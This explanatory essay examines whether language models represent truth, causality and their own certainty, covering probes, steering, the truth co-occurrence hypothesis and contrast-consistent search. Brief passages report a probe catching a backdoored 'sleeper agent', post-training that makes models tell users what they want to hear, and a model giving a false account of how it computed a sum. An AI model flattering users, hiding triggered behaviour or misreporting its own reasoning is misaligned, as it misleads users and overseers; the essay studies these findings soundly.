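# Whether language models represent truth and causality, and how to judge the certainty of their answers

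## How a language model works, and what it would mean for it to represent something

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. Given a passage, it computes how likely each possible continuation is. It writes answers, essays and computer code by picking one continuation, adding it to the passage and repeating the process. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on models of this kind.

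People often claim that because a language model learns only to predict the next word, it has no concept of truth, no grasp of cause and effect, and no idea how sure it is. This claim conflates how models learn, what their internal calculations contain, and how far anyone should trust what they write about themselves. Separating these issues requires some knowledge of how the models work.

### Tokens and next-token probabilities

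Before a model processes any text, software cuts the text into tokens: words, parts of words, punctuation marks. Take the prompt "The capital of Australia is". The model's output for this prompt is not yet a word. It is a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary, and the probabilities add up to 1. With made-up numbers, the top of the list might look like this (the last column comes into play below):

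| Next token | Probability | Loss if the text really continues this way |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| Sydney | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| the | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| located | 0.03 | 3.51 |
| all other tokens together | 0.02 | |

To produce text, the software samples one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the prompt and runs the model again on the longer text. In this example, it picks "Canberra" 70% of the time and "Sydney" 20% of the time. Someone who asks once and gets "Sydney" sees a false answer stated without qualification and can't tell from it that "Canberra" was more than three times as likely. The software can also pick the most likely token every time, which removes the randomness.

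The probability of an answer several tokens long is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed given the tokens before it. If the model gives "New" a probability of 0.5 and then gives "Zealand" 0.9, the probability of "New Zealand" is 0.45.

These are all probabilities of wordings. Most of the 0.05 on "the" probably belongs to sentences that continue "the city of Canberra", so it does not count as probability for a different capital.

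### Pretraining, post-training and the assistant

The probabilities come out of a calculation with billions of adjustable numbers, the model's parameters, and training sets them. In the first stage, pretraining, the model receives passages from a huge body of text and predicts each next token, and an algorithm scores the prediction against the token that really came next. The score is the loss:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

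Here $x_t$ is the actual token at position $t$, $p$ is the probability the model gave it given everything before it, and $N$ is the number of tokens. The loss is the average of minus the log probability of the actual next token. If the passage continues with "Canberra", the loss at that position is −ln 0.70, about 0.36. If it continues with "Sydney", the loss is −ln 0.20, about 1.61. If the model had given the actual token a probability of one in ten thousand, the loss would be about 9.21. After each batch of text, the algorithm adjusts the parameters so that the model would give slightly higher probabilities to the tokens that actually occurred.

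No term in that formula mentions truth. If the passage says that the capital is Sydney, the algorithm nudges the model towards "Sydney".

Pretraining produces a base model, which only continues text. Given the question "What is the capital of Australia?", it may well continue with a second quiz question, because quiz questions on web pages come in lists. Post-training turns this model into the assistant that people use. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes the best-known method, in which the model generates several answers to one prompt, people rate them, and further training shifts the model towards the kind of answer that got high ratings. This makes models more conversational and also, in the paper's words, better at "telling users what they want to hear".

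Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) described models that "think out loud" at length before giving a final answer, and current assistants also search the web and run code. So an answer about Australia may be based on a page the assistant has just fetched, and the answer to a sum may come from a calculator program. The common claim is about the bare predictor, so even where it holds for a base model, it may not hold for an assistant. Likewise, evidence against the claim from one kind of system may not apply to the other.

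### Activations and probes

A language model calculates its probabilities from the prompt in many steps, and anyone who has the model's parameters can inspect each one. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) describe these steps in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, then passes the lists through a series of layers (sixty in the model they studied). Each layer rewrites every token's list using that list and the lists of the tokens before it. These lists are the model's activations. A token's activations can only contain information from that token and earlier ones. In "The earth is round", the activations for "The" cannot contain anything about roundness, while those for "round" can contain information from the entire sentence. So researchers looking for a judgement about a statement usually examine the activations for its last token, in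 a fairly late layer.

The numbers carry no labels. To find out whether they contain a given property, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that receives the activations and never sees the text. For truth, the recipe is to run a few thousand labelled statements through the model, save the activations for the last token of each, and fit a set of weights so that a weighted sum comes out high for true statements and low for false ones:

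$$\hat{y} = g(w \cdot h + b)$$

where $h$ is the list of activations, $w$ and $b$ are the numbers the probe learns, and $g$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The weights $w$ pick out a direction in the space of activations, and when the property is truth, researchers speak of a truth direction. Herrmann and Levinstein liken the procedure to working out from a brain scan alone whether a person believes a claim.

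If a probe succeeds on statements it wasn't trained on, the property can be recovered from the activations. *What do your logits know?* (2026) gives sentence structure as one of several examples of information that probes have recovered beyond what the next-token predictions contain. But a probe can also succeed for bad reasons, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) list several in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of models. The probe may detect something that merely accompanies the property, as word frequency accompanies part of speech. A very flexible probe may compute the property itself from partial information in the activations. One check is to train a second probe on randomly shuffled labels and subtract its accuracy from that of the first. If the first probe scores 90% and the second 85%, we can infer little about the model from the 90%.

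Accuracy also depends on the cutoff chosen to separate "true" from "false". AUROC needs no cutoff. It is the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares the name B58 with a BMW engine. Of six candidate answers, two were right ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four were wrong ("BMW", "BMW Group", "BMW engines" and "Stellantis"), which makes eight pairs of a right answer and a wrong one. The model was most likely to write "BMW", with a probability of 0.761, followed by "Volvo" with 0.012, and least likely to write "Volvo Buses". Ranking the answers by this probability put the right answer higher in 3 of the 8 pairs, for an AUROC of 0.375, which is worse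 than guessing. A probe on the activations ranked both right answers above all four wrong ones, for an AUROC of 1.

For a single question, this fraction of pairs is in effect the AUROC, though published figures usually pool cases from many questions. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. It is perfect here even though the probe's scores for the two right answers, 0.465 and 0.080, would be very poor as probabilities.

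### Steering, and the difference between present and used

In the Volvo case, the activations distinguished the right answer from wrong ones, yet the model never wrote "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 sampled answers. A model can contain information that doesn't affect what it writes, perhaps left over from an earlier step of the calculation. To find out whether it does, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the answers change.

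Researchers usually test whether a direction influences a model's answers by steering. They average the activations over one group of prompts, such as true statements, and subtract the average over a contrasting group to get a direction $v$. While the model runs, they replace its activations $h$ with $h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength, and observe the output. If steering along the supposed truth direction makes the model call false statements true, then whatever lies along that direction influences its answers. Two related tests erase the component of $h$ along the probe's direction or replace it with the component from a different prompt.

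Barez and colleagues warn about each of these. A model may hold the same information in several places, so erasing one copy may change nothing even if the model uses that information. A push along $v$ may also shift other properties, which may be what changes the output. And a direction found with one set of prompts may not work on another. Still, if an intervention changes the output as predicted, that is much better evidence that the model uses the information than any probe accuracy.

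A probe can work as an alarm without evidence that the model uses the information it detects, as long as it goes off at the right time. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which MacDiarmid and colleagues tested a probe on a "sleeper agent", a model with a hidden harmful behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger. They built the probe from a few contrasting yes and no answers to questions such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, and it detected the triggered cases with an AUROC above 99%.

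### Encoding, using and reporting

Much of the dispute over whether models "represent" truth comes from different uses of the word. Machine learning researchers may call any activation a representation, as Harding (2023) points out in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*. Harding adopts a stricter definition from the philosophy of cognitive science: activations represent a property if they carry information about it, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the activations could in principle misrepresent the property. Philosophers disagree about whether the last condition is necessary. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops it, and Herrmann and Levinstein consider it redundant for truth, since any model that internally marks claims as true can mark false ones.

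The most important condition for representation is that some process uses the information. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) gives the example of tree rings, which carry information about a tree's age but don't represent it. They would represent it only if some process operated on them in a way that depends on what they are about.

The common claim raises at least four questions. Do a model's activations encode whether a statement is true, or what causes what? Does the model use that encoding when it writes? When someone asks about the encoded information, do the model's answers match it? And if an answer is given as a probability, is it calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the claims assigned a probability of 80% turn out to be true? The answer can be yes to some of these questions and no to others.

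Encoding is the easiest to show and also the easiest to overstate. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), a study of whether models encode the direction of cause and effect, sets three sensible requirements. The readout must recover the answer that the evidence supports. It must switch to the opposite answer when a minimal change to the item reverses the causal direction, which shows that it isn't following the wording. Control readouts, including one along a random direction, must do no better than chance. Even meeting all three requirements doesn't justify treating a readout's numbers as the model's own degrees of belief. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine a forecaster whose uncle always gives wrong stock tips. The forecaster predicts the market well by reversing every tip. All the information comes from the uncle, but the forecasts aren't what he believes, since he invests according to his own tips.

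The clearest small demonstration that a model uses a representation comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). When Claude 3.5 Haiku had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the researchers found activations representing Texas partway through the calculation. They replaced these with activations representing California, and the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento, so the model was using the intermediate step to produce its answer.

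The same model passes the test of use but fails the test of report when it adds 36 and 59. It uses two paths at once. One estimates the rough size of the sum, the other works out the last digit exactly, and together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model describes carrying the 1, as taught in school. Anthropic suggests this is because the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations that people wrote, but had to learn to do arithmetic without such a guide. Anthropic also says its method captures only a fraction of the total computation, even on short prompts, so the model may be using more than these two paths. Its explanation would be accurate only if the computation not captured included carrying the 1.

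Models have also failed to report what they represent in other settings. *Structured but Silent* (2026) examined whether Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, represents which capabilities a query calls for. Probes got all three labels of a query right 94.02% of the time, while the model got 68.04% when asked to do the same classification in words after seeing four examples. Part of this gap may come from practice, since a probe learns the labelling scheme in training and the model had only the four examples. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that models' descriptions of their own behaviour fit other models about as well. People can't report much of what their brains do either. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) makes this comparison, noting that a person can describe a plan to go shopping but not the processing that adjusts their posture. Hugging Face's *J-Space*,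 which discusses that research, describes an intervention that disrupted a model's explicit reports and flexible reasoning about Spanish but left its automatic processing of the language intact. If this finding holds widely, a model can lose the ability to report a fact and still use it.

Calibration is also a separate matter, because a stated probability can be accurate without reporting anything internal. Suppose a model has learned in training that answers to questions about minor medieval bishops are usually wrong, so it writes "30% sure" for every such question. If it's right on 30% of them, it is perfectly calibrated on those questions, even though it hasn't used any information about its own state on the particular question. *Don't Ask* (2026) uses Comsa and Shanahan's definition of introspection, which requires a causal connection between the internal state and the report, so the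 model's estimate would not count as introspection. It may still be enough for a user who only wants to know how far to trust the answer.

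## Whether predicting text can teach a model to track truth

The training loss contains no term for truth, and critics of language models build a general argument on that fact. Nobody states it in quite this form, but the parts are all in print:

1. Pretraining scores a model only on how well it predicts the next token of a text.
2. Text is all the model receives. It never encounters the things the text describes, or the purposes of the people who wrote it.
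3. A system learns only what its training gives it a reason to learn.
4. So pretraining can't teach a model how sentences relate to the world.
5. A sentence is true if it fits the world, so a system that hasn't learned that relation has no grasp of truth.
6. So a pretrained model has no grasp of truth. When it writes something true, that is because it imitates people who mostly write true things.

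Premise 1 is correct for base models, and premise 5 is a fairly ordinary view of truth. The problems are in the steps from 2 to 4.

### Where the argument comes from

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) gave the best-known defence of those steps. They define form as anything observable in language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. They define meaning as a relation $M \subseteq E \times I$, a set of pairs $(e, i)$ of an expression $e$ and a communicative intent $i$ that a speaker might use $e$ to convey. Intents concern things outside language, and understanding an expression means working out $i$ from $e$. They argue that a language model cannot learn which intents go with which expressions because it receives an enormous number of expressions but never an intent.

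In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and type messages to each other through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen anything on the islands, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and answers A itself. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to say that to similarly worded messages, and A is satisfied. Then a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them. The octopus doesn't know what to reply. When Bender and Koller typed A's plea into GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, it produced "You're not going to get away with this!"

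The bear example has proved a poor forecast, since current assistants give sensible advice in such cases. But assistants have been through post-training, and many have also learned from images, while Bender and Koller's claim covers only systems trained just to predict text. They hold that no amount of text would be enough to teach such a system meaning. For example, they argue that a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, could not be expected to run a program if it had never been shown what a program outputs. They concede that the code contains unit tests, small checks that state which output a program should give for which input, and that a learner able to recognise these as tests might pick up some of the meaning of Java.

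This concession covers more than it seems to, because ordinary text contains many things that work like unit tests. People write questions followed by answers, forecasts followed by results, and recipes followed by comments on how they turned out. Bender and Koller reply that human developers would have to give the learner the ability to recognise a unit test. The dispute is over whether prediction alone could produce that ability.

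The phrase "stochastic parrots" comes from a 2021 paper that Bender wrote with Timnit Gebru and others. The paper, as quoted in *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024), describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data. This adds the claim that models work by recombining pieces of old text. *Existential Conversations* states that current models are surely more than that.

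In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), the computer scientist Murray Shanahan warned that words such as "knows", "believes" and "thinks" make these systems seem more human than they are. He wrote that a bare language model doesn't really know anything, because all it fundamentally does is predict sequences. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he rejected the common reading that a model is therefore nothing but a sequence predictor. He distrusts philosophical claims that "X is Y" or "X is not Y", and prefers to ask how people use a word or ought to use it. He also distinguishes the bare model from the larger systems that go by the same name. On this approach, whether a system "believes" something depends partly on how we decide to use the word "believes", so we can't settle the question just by pointing out that the system predicts tokens.

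Some philosophers put the conclusion more strongly and say that chatbots produce bullshit. They use the word in Harry Frankfurt's sense, which is speech by someone who doesn't care whether it is true, unlike a liar, who has to steer away from the truth. They argue that a chatbot is indifferent to truth whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it doesn't intend to convey truths, and any intentions it does have reflect its design, which is to produce convincing text. The first half of this argument proves little, because a thermometer has no intentions and still tracks the temperature. The second half may well be right for base models, but indifference to truth is compatible with knowing what is true. An advertiser, for example, may know a product well and still not care whether the claims in an ad are true.

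In *Language Without Propositions*, Mácha (2026) tries to close this gap. Human bullshitters ignore a norm of truthfulness that they understand, but according to Mácha, a language model has no concept of truth. Mácha separates two problems. The truth source problem is that neither the training text nor the user's prompt reliably marks which claims are true. The truth representation problem is that a model has no internal way to represent a claim as true or false, because it represents meaning at the level of tokens, while only whole sentences, or the propositions they express, can be true. Mácha blames the second problem for most hallucinations, the plausible falsehoods that models present as fact.

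Mácha's version is the easiest of these to test, since it specifies what should be missing inside the model. But it has a problem from the start, because the activations for a sentence's last token can reflect the whole sentence.

### What the loss rewards without mentioning it

Premise 3, that a system learns only what its training gives it a reason to learn, is false if it means that a system learns only what its objective has a term for. The loss has no term for verbs, yet probes recover sentence structure from activations. The premise is roughly right if it means that a system learns only what helps it score better, but then the argument works only if knowing what is true never helps to predict text. That is a claim about texts and the people who write them, and no one can settle it by looking at the loss formula.

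In reply to the parrot argument, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that a model could represent the world as a means of predicting the next word. They add that the parrot argument would count against people too, since natural selection rewards reproduction, not true belief, but still produced animals that can tell where the food is. They also argue that representations can emerge without anyone training for them, and that the parrot argument conflicts with what researchers have found inside models. The first three replies show that models might represent the world, but only the last could show that they do.

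They have no firm verdict on the octopus. It certainly has information about the catapult, because it can predict who will say what about it. Whether it represents the catapult depends on what goes on inside it, which the story doesn't specify. They suggest that a clever enough octopus could form hypotheses about what kind of world would produce such messages, much as scientists formed hypotheses about things too small to see. They cite 2024 experiments by Shai and colleagues as support. These experiments trained models on sequences generated by processes with hidden states. The models received only the outputs, but their activations came to encode the probability of each hidden state given the sequence so far.

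That is a good answer to the idea that a system can't track what it never encounters, but it doesn't quite show that a model can learn to track truth. In those experiments, the hidden process generates every token by a fixed rule, whereas the world affects text through people, who are sometimes wrong. A model could represent much of what people say without representing which of them is right. Goldstein and Levinstein consider the evidence that models represent the world to be strong, but they leave open whether models have beliefs and desires, since these would also require stable dispositions to act.

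Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for calling a model's internal representation of truth belief-like. It should be accurate, marking true statements as true where the model can be expected to know. It should be coherent, so that the probabilities for a statement and its negation add up to 1, for example. It should be uniform, working the same way across geography, arithmetic and every other subject. And the model should use it. A representation can easily satisfy accuracy and coherence by accident. A marker for "people often write this" would be accurate on most simple facts, and many structures inside a model are likely to be roughly coherent. Uniformity comes in degrees, and Herrmann and Levinstein expect real models to fall in the middle. They also acknowledge that on many accounts a belief needs no internal representation, so a system could fail their test and still have beliefs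 in a looser sense.

### The truth co-occurrence hypothesis

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reason why predicting text should favour truth in particular. Its "truth co-occurrence hypothesis" is that people who write one false thing tend to write others. For example, a page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to call the Earth flat. A model that recognises the first claim as false can therefore predict the page better by raising the probability of a second false claim.

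To check whether falsehoods cluster, they used MAVEN-FACT, a set of articles in which every event is labeled by whether it happened. Of the 71,274 events with a definite label, in 2,913 articles, 2.09% were labeled "certain-false". If these were scattered at random, the probability that two events from the same article were both certain-false would be 0.0209², or 0.00044. The actual probability was 0.0009, about twice as high.

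But these figures show that negated events cluster, not that false statements do. Li, Peng and colleagues (2024), who built the dataset for *MAVEN-FACT*, told their annotators to judge each event from the text alone. An event counts as certain-false when the article itself reports that it didn't happen. The sinking in "The ship did not sink" is therefore certain-false, even though the sentence may be true. Such events would be expected to cluster in any article about a cancelled tour or a failed attack. Conspiracy websites make the hypothesis plausible anyway, but this number doesn't establish it.

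### How much tracking truth would help

Ravfogel and colleagues next asked what would follow if the hypothesis held. They built an artificial language in which every text has four tokens, $x\ y\ x'\ y'$, where $x$ and $x'$ are subjects and $y$ and $y'$ are attributes. Each subject $x$ has exactly one correct attribute, $g(x)$. For example, if the subjects were countries and the attributes were capitals, a true text would be "France Paris Japan Tokyo". With probability $\rho$, both attributes are correct. Otherwise the generator picks both at random from all the attributes, which might give "France Rome Japan Oslo". True and false texts don't differ in style, so a model can recognise a false one only by comparing the first attribute with what it has learned about the first subject.

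Suppose that 80% of texts are true and that a model has memorised every capital. After "France Paris Japan" or "France Rome Japan", a model that ignores the first pair will give Tokyo a probability of 0.8 and spread the remaining 0.2 over the whole list. A model that checks the first pair can give Tokyo a probability of 1 after a correct pair and give every attribute the same probability after a wrong one. On a true text, checking reduces the loss by −log₂ 0.8 = 0.32 bits. (Bits measure loss with base-2 logarithms, and one bit is about 0.69 on the natural-logarithm scale.) On a false text, it reduces the loss by −log₂ 0.2 = 2.32 bits, because the checking model gives whatever random attribute comes next five times the probability. The average reduction is 0.8 × 0.32 + 0.2 × 2.32 = 0.72 bits per text.

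For any $\rho$, and a long list of attributes, the average saving is

$$H_2(\rho) = -\rho \log_2 \rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

which is known as the binary entropy of $\rho$.

| Share of true texts (ρ) | Saving on a true text (bits) | Saving on a false text (bits) | Average saving (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.32 | 2.32 | 0.72 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 6.64 | 0.08 |
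| 0.999 | 0.001 | 9.97 | 0.01 |

When nearly all texts are true, the average gain is tiny, but the gain on the rare false text is large. So in this small world, the sceptic's premise 3 supports the view that training can teach a model to track truth. Learning whether a text is true lowers the model's loss, even though the loss has no term for truth.

### How a small model separates true from false

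A reason to learn something doesn't guarantee that training will find a way to do it. Ravfogel and colleagues trained a very small model with one layer and worked out what it does. In the simplest version each token has its own slots in the activations, so one can read the result directly. After training, each token of the first pair adds to or subtracts from certain slots. With every strength set to 1 for simplicity, it looks like this:

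| | France slot | Italy slot | Paris slot | Rome slot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added by "France" | −1 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Added by "Paris" | +1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Total for "France Paris" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Added by "Rome" | 0 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Total for "France Rome" | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |

The +1 that "France" adds to the Paris slot is the memorised fact that lets the model predict "Paris". Training produces this entry first. The subtractions come later, and the entry that links "Paris" back to France comes last. Once all of these are in place, the two tokens of a pair cancel each other out if the pair is correct but not if it is wrong.

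In general the strengths differ. If the subject adds $-\alpha_1$ to its own slot and $+\beta_1$ to that of its correct attribute, while the attribute adds $+\alpha_2$ to the slot of its correct subject and $-\beta_2$ to its own, then

$$\|\text{total for a true pair}\|^2 = \|\text{total for a false pair}\|^2 - 2\alpha_1\alpha_2 - 2\beta_1\beta_2$$

where $\|\cdot\|$ is the length, or norm, of a list of numbers: the square root of the sum of their squares. All the strengths are positive, so true pairs always give the shorter total. In the table the squared lengths are 0 and 4.

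A standard probe can't detect this difference yet, because it computes a weighted sum, and length is not a weighted sum. For example, swapping the capitals in the true pairs "France Paris" and "Italy Rome" gives the false pairs "France Rome" and "Italy Paris". Each token contributes the same amount whichever token it is paired with, so the activations of the two true pairs add up to the same list of numbers as those of the two false pairs. Any weighted sum therefore has the same combined score on the true pairs as on the false ones, so it can't be above a cutoff for both true pairs and below it for both false ones.

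Normalisation makes the difference readable by dividing the activations by their length. Language models do this routinely to keep the numbers in a manageable range. Besides the entries in the table, the activations contain fixed ones, such as an entry of 1 that marks the token's position in the text. At the second token, the fixed entries have a combined squared length of 2. A correct pair adds nothing to this, so the length is √2. A wrong pair adds four entries of magnitude ½ (the model averages over the two tokens), which brings the length to √3. After division, the position entry is 1/√2 = 0.71 for a correct pair and 1/√3 = 0.58 for a wrong one. A probe that uses only this entry, with a cutoff of 0.64, separates true from false perfectly.

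The same division adjusts the model's confidence. At the third token, say "Japan", the Tokyo slot receives a positive entry. If the first pair was correct, no leftover entry competes with Tokyo, and dividing by the short length keeps Tokyo's score high. If the pair was "France Rome", the leftover entry for Paris is as large as the one for Tokyo, and the greater length shrinks both. So the model assigns Tokyo a high probability after a true pair and spreads probability more widely after a false one. This is crude, since Paris should not be a leading candidate after "Japan", but it lowers the loss.

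### Facts first, truth later

Ravfogel and colleagues then trained a version with nothing fixed in advance, using 512 subjects, 512 attributes and 99% true texts. The model first memorised the facts. Within 1,000 batches, it gave the correct second attribute a probability near 1, whether the text was true or false. After about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million texts, a linear probe could suddenly separate true texts from false ones. At about the same time, the model began to give the correct attribute a lower probability after a wrong first pair. This order makes sense because a model cannot detect a mismatch with Paris before it has learned that France goes with Paris. In this version too, the probe did no better than chance on activations from before the normalisation step.

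The separation appeared even when only one text in a thousand was false, though it took longer. It never appeared when all the texts were true, because the model learned to ignore the first pair, which no longer held any useful information. (The simplified version cannot learn to ignore that pair, so the separation appears even without false texts.) Mácha suspects that a model trained only on true propositions might still fail to represent them as true. That happened in this setting, where the model trained only on true texts learned the facts but had no way to notice a falsehood.

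Size also mattered, as the model never separated true from false when its activations were only 32 numbers long. With 64 or more numbers, the probe's AUROC ended up between 0.75 and 0.96.

### Tests on models trained on real text

Real models have dozens of layers and learn from messy text, so Ravfogel and colleagues checked how much of this carries over. They first trained small models of a standard design on English sentences from CounterFact, a collection of simple facts such as where people were born and which languages they speak. The same two phases appeared. But the researchers had built the clustering into the data by pairing true sentences with true ones and false with false.

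Meta's Llama 3 8B is a better test, because it was trained on whatever people happened to write. Ravfogel and colleagues had it complete sentences about which language someone speaks. After two false sentences of the same kind, the probability of the correct language was about 4.5 times lower than after two true ones. When they steered the model towards the true end of its truth direction, that probability tended to rise, even after false sentences. So Llama's truth direction, which a probe reads with over 95% accuracy on these facts, also affects the model's predictions in the way the hypothesis requires, though the test covered only one kind of fact.

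To see whether the two phases occur in ordinary pretraining, they examined Pythia-6.9B, an open model for which the research group EleutherAI published copies saved throughout training. Each input was a string of four factual statements, of which the first three were either all true or all false. The table shows some of the saved stages. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, and the last column shows how much higher it was after false statements than after true ones.

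| Training step | Facts completed correctly | AUROC of a probe for whether the preceding statements were true | Extra entropy after false statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| 3,000 | 24% | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 10,000 | 55% | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| 20,000 | 66% | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| 60,000 | 77% | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| 110,000 | 85% | 0.84 | 0.49 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.83 | 0.52 |

Memorisation comes first here too, but the phases overlap and there is no abrupt change. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest this is because new facts keep appearing throughout a real model's training. They also found no sign that normalisation creates the separation in Pythia, where the truth signal builds up gradually over many layers. The cancellation mechanism therefore shows that predicting text can produce a truth direction, but large models probably develop one in some other way, or in several ways.

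### When the most common claim is false

The truth source problem remains, because the "true" attribute in the artificial language is only the one that occurs most often with its subject. If most texts paired Australia with Sydney, the model would store Sydney as the fact and treat "Australia Canberra" as false. Mácha gives real examples. The myth that people use only 10% of their brains appears in print considerably more often than the correction, and large text collections from before 2020 contain many outdated claims, such as that Pluto is the ninth planet.

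In real text, a myth can be common overall but rare in documents that get most other things right. A model that recognises such documents could in principle give their claims more weight than a simple count would. The toy model can't show whether this happens, because its errors are random and never agree with one another. Real errors often do agree, which Ravfogel and colleagues list among the differences between their setting and the real world. If two schools of writers each had their own consistent set of beliefs, co-occurrence would help a model tell the schools apart, but nothing in the loss would mark either one as right.

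The result is mixed by Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria. The truth direction is accurate about whatever the training text mostly claims, and steering Llama shows that it uses this direction. Coherence doesn't apply in a language with no negation or "if". Uniformity is untested here because each small CounterFact model learned only one kind of fact.

Bender and Koller could also correctly point out that the tokens in the artificial language don't mean anything. The model would develop the same truth direction if "France" and "Paris" were replaced with the numbers 17 and 402. The direction detects agreement with stored associations, none of which links "Paris" to a city, so a truth direction alone is no evidence that a model understands what it reads. In real text, though, the associations come mostly from people who looked at the world or read someone who did. Goldstein and Levinstein compare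 the case to a barometer, which represents a coming storm although the storm doesn't cause the reading, because falling air pressure causes both. A model's record of what people write can carry information about the world in the same indirect way, with the errors this introduces.

The evidence supports the bullshit thesis better than Mácha's stronger claim. Llama had information about whether the preceding sentences were false, and when they were, it used that information to make the correct answer less likely. For a base model this is good prediction, since false statements tend to follow false statements. A base model can therefore detect that a passage is false and continue it with more false statements, which is much closer to what Frankfurt's bullshitter does than to the behavior of a machine in which the notion of truth plays no part.

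## What can be read from a model's internal states about truth

Researchers were looking for truth directions in real models well before Ravfogel and colleagues proposed an explanation for them. The first attempts, in 2022 and 2023, produced probes with good reported accuracy, but these probes then failed on sentences containing the word "not". Later work explained most of that failure and found new failures.

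### Probes trained on labelled statements

The most direct method needs statements already labelled true or false. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) collected 6,084 of them on six subjects, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" (true) and "Alan Turing invented the power loom" (false), and ran them through OPT-6.7B, an open model from Meta. Their probes were small neural networks that predicted from the model's activations whether a statement was true. They trained each probe on five subjects and tested it on the sixth.

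Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the experiment on LLaMA 30B, a larger Meta model, and added a seventh set of statements, about capitals. Their probes correctly classified between 73% (animals) and 97% (capitals) of the statements using the fourth-last layer, though the score on capitals partly reflects overlap with the statements about cities. They also negated some of the statements, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table shows the accuracy on scientific facts.

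| Layer | Original facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% |
| Fourth-last | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% |
| Eighth-last | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% |

Guessing would get 50%, so at 37% the probes mislabelled most negated statements. A probe that detects whether the words in a sentence go together would make this mistake, because "earth", "orbit" and "sun" go together with or without a "not". For the last column, Levinstein and Herrmann added the original facts and 550 labelled negations about companies to the training data. The training data then included the positive form of every fact in the test, but the probes still did only a little better than guessing.

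Levinstein and Herrmann also gave a general reason to distrust probes trained on labeled statements. People can label statements reliably only when the truth is uncontroversial. Among such statements, the true ones are also the ones that are easy to verify online, appear in textbooks and are believed by most Westerners. A probe could detect any of these properties instead of truth and score just as well.

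### A direction found without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without labels by relying on logic: a statement and its negation can't both be true. Their method, contrast-consistent search, starts from yes-or-no questions, and nobody has to know the answers. The model processes each question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". The researchers subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No", to remove the trace of the word itself. An algorithm then looks for a direction that assigns the two versions probabilities of being true, $p^+$ and $p^-$, with the lowest average loss:

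$$L = \big[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big]^2 + \min\{p^+, p^-\}^2$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second term prevents the algorithm from making the first zero by assigning a probability of 0.5 to everything.

| $p^+$ and $p^-$ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
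| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

The last two rows show why Levinstein and Herrmann warn against treating these outputs as degrees of belief. The loss is always lower for 0.99 than for 0.6, however uncertain the model is. It also stays the same if "true" and "false" are swapped, so it can't determine which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues counted whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy, which makes 50% the lowest possible score.

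The method was right 71.2% of the time, averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, corrected for any bias towards "yes" or "no", and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. Burns and colleagues also tested the effect of putting a series of wrongly answered questions before each prompt. This had little effect on most of the models, but a question-answering model called UnifiedQA began to imitate the errors, and its accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The direction in its activations scored 82.1% before and 83.8% after, so the activations still contained the right answers while the model was giving more wrong ones.

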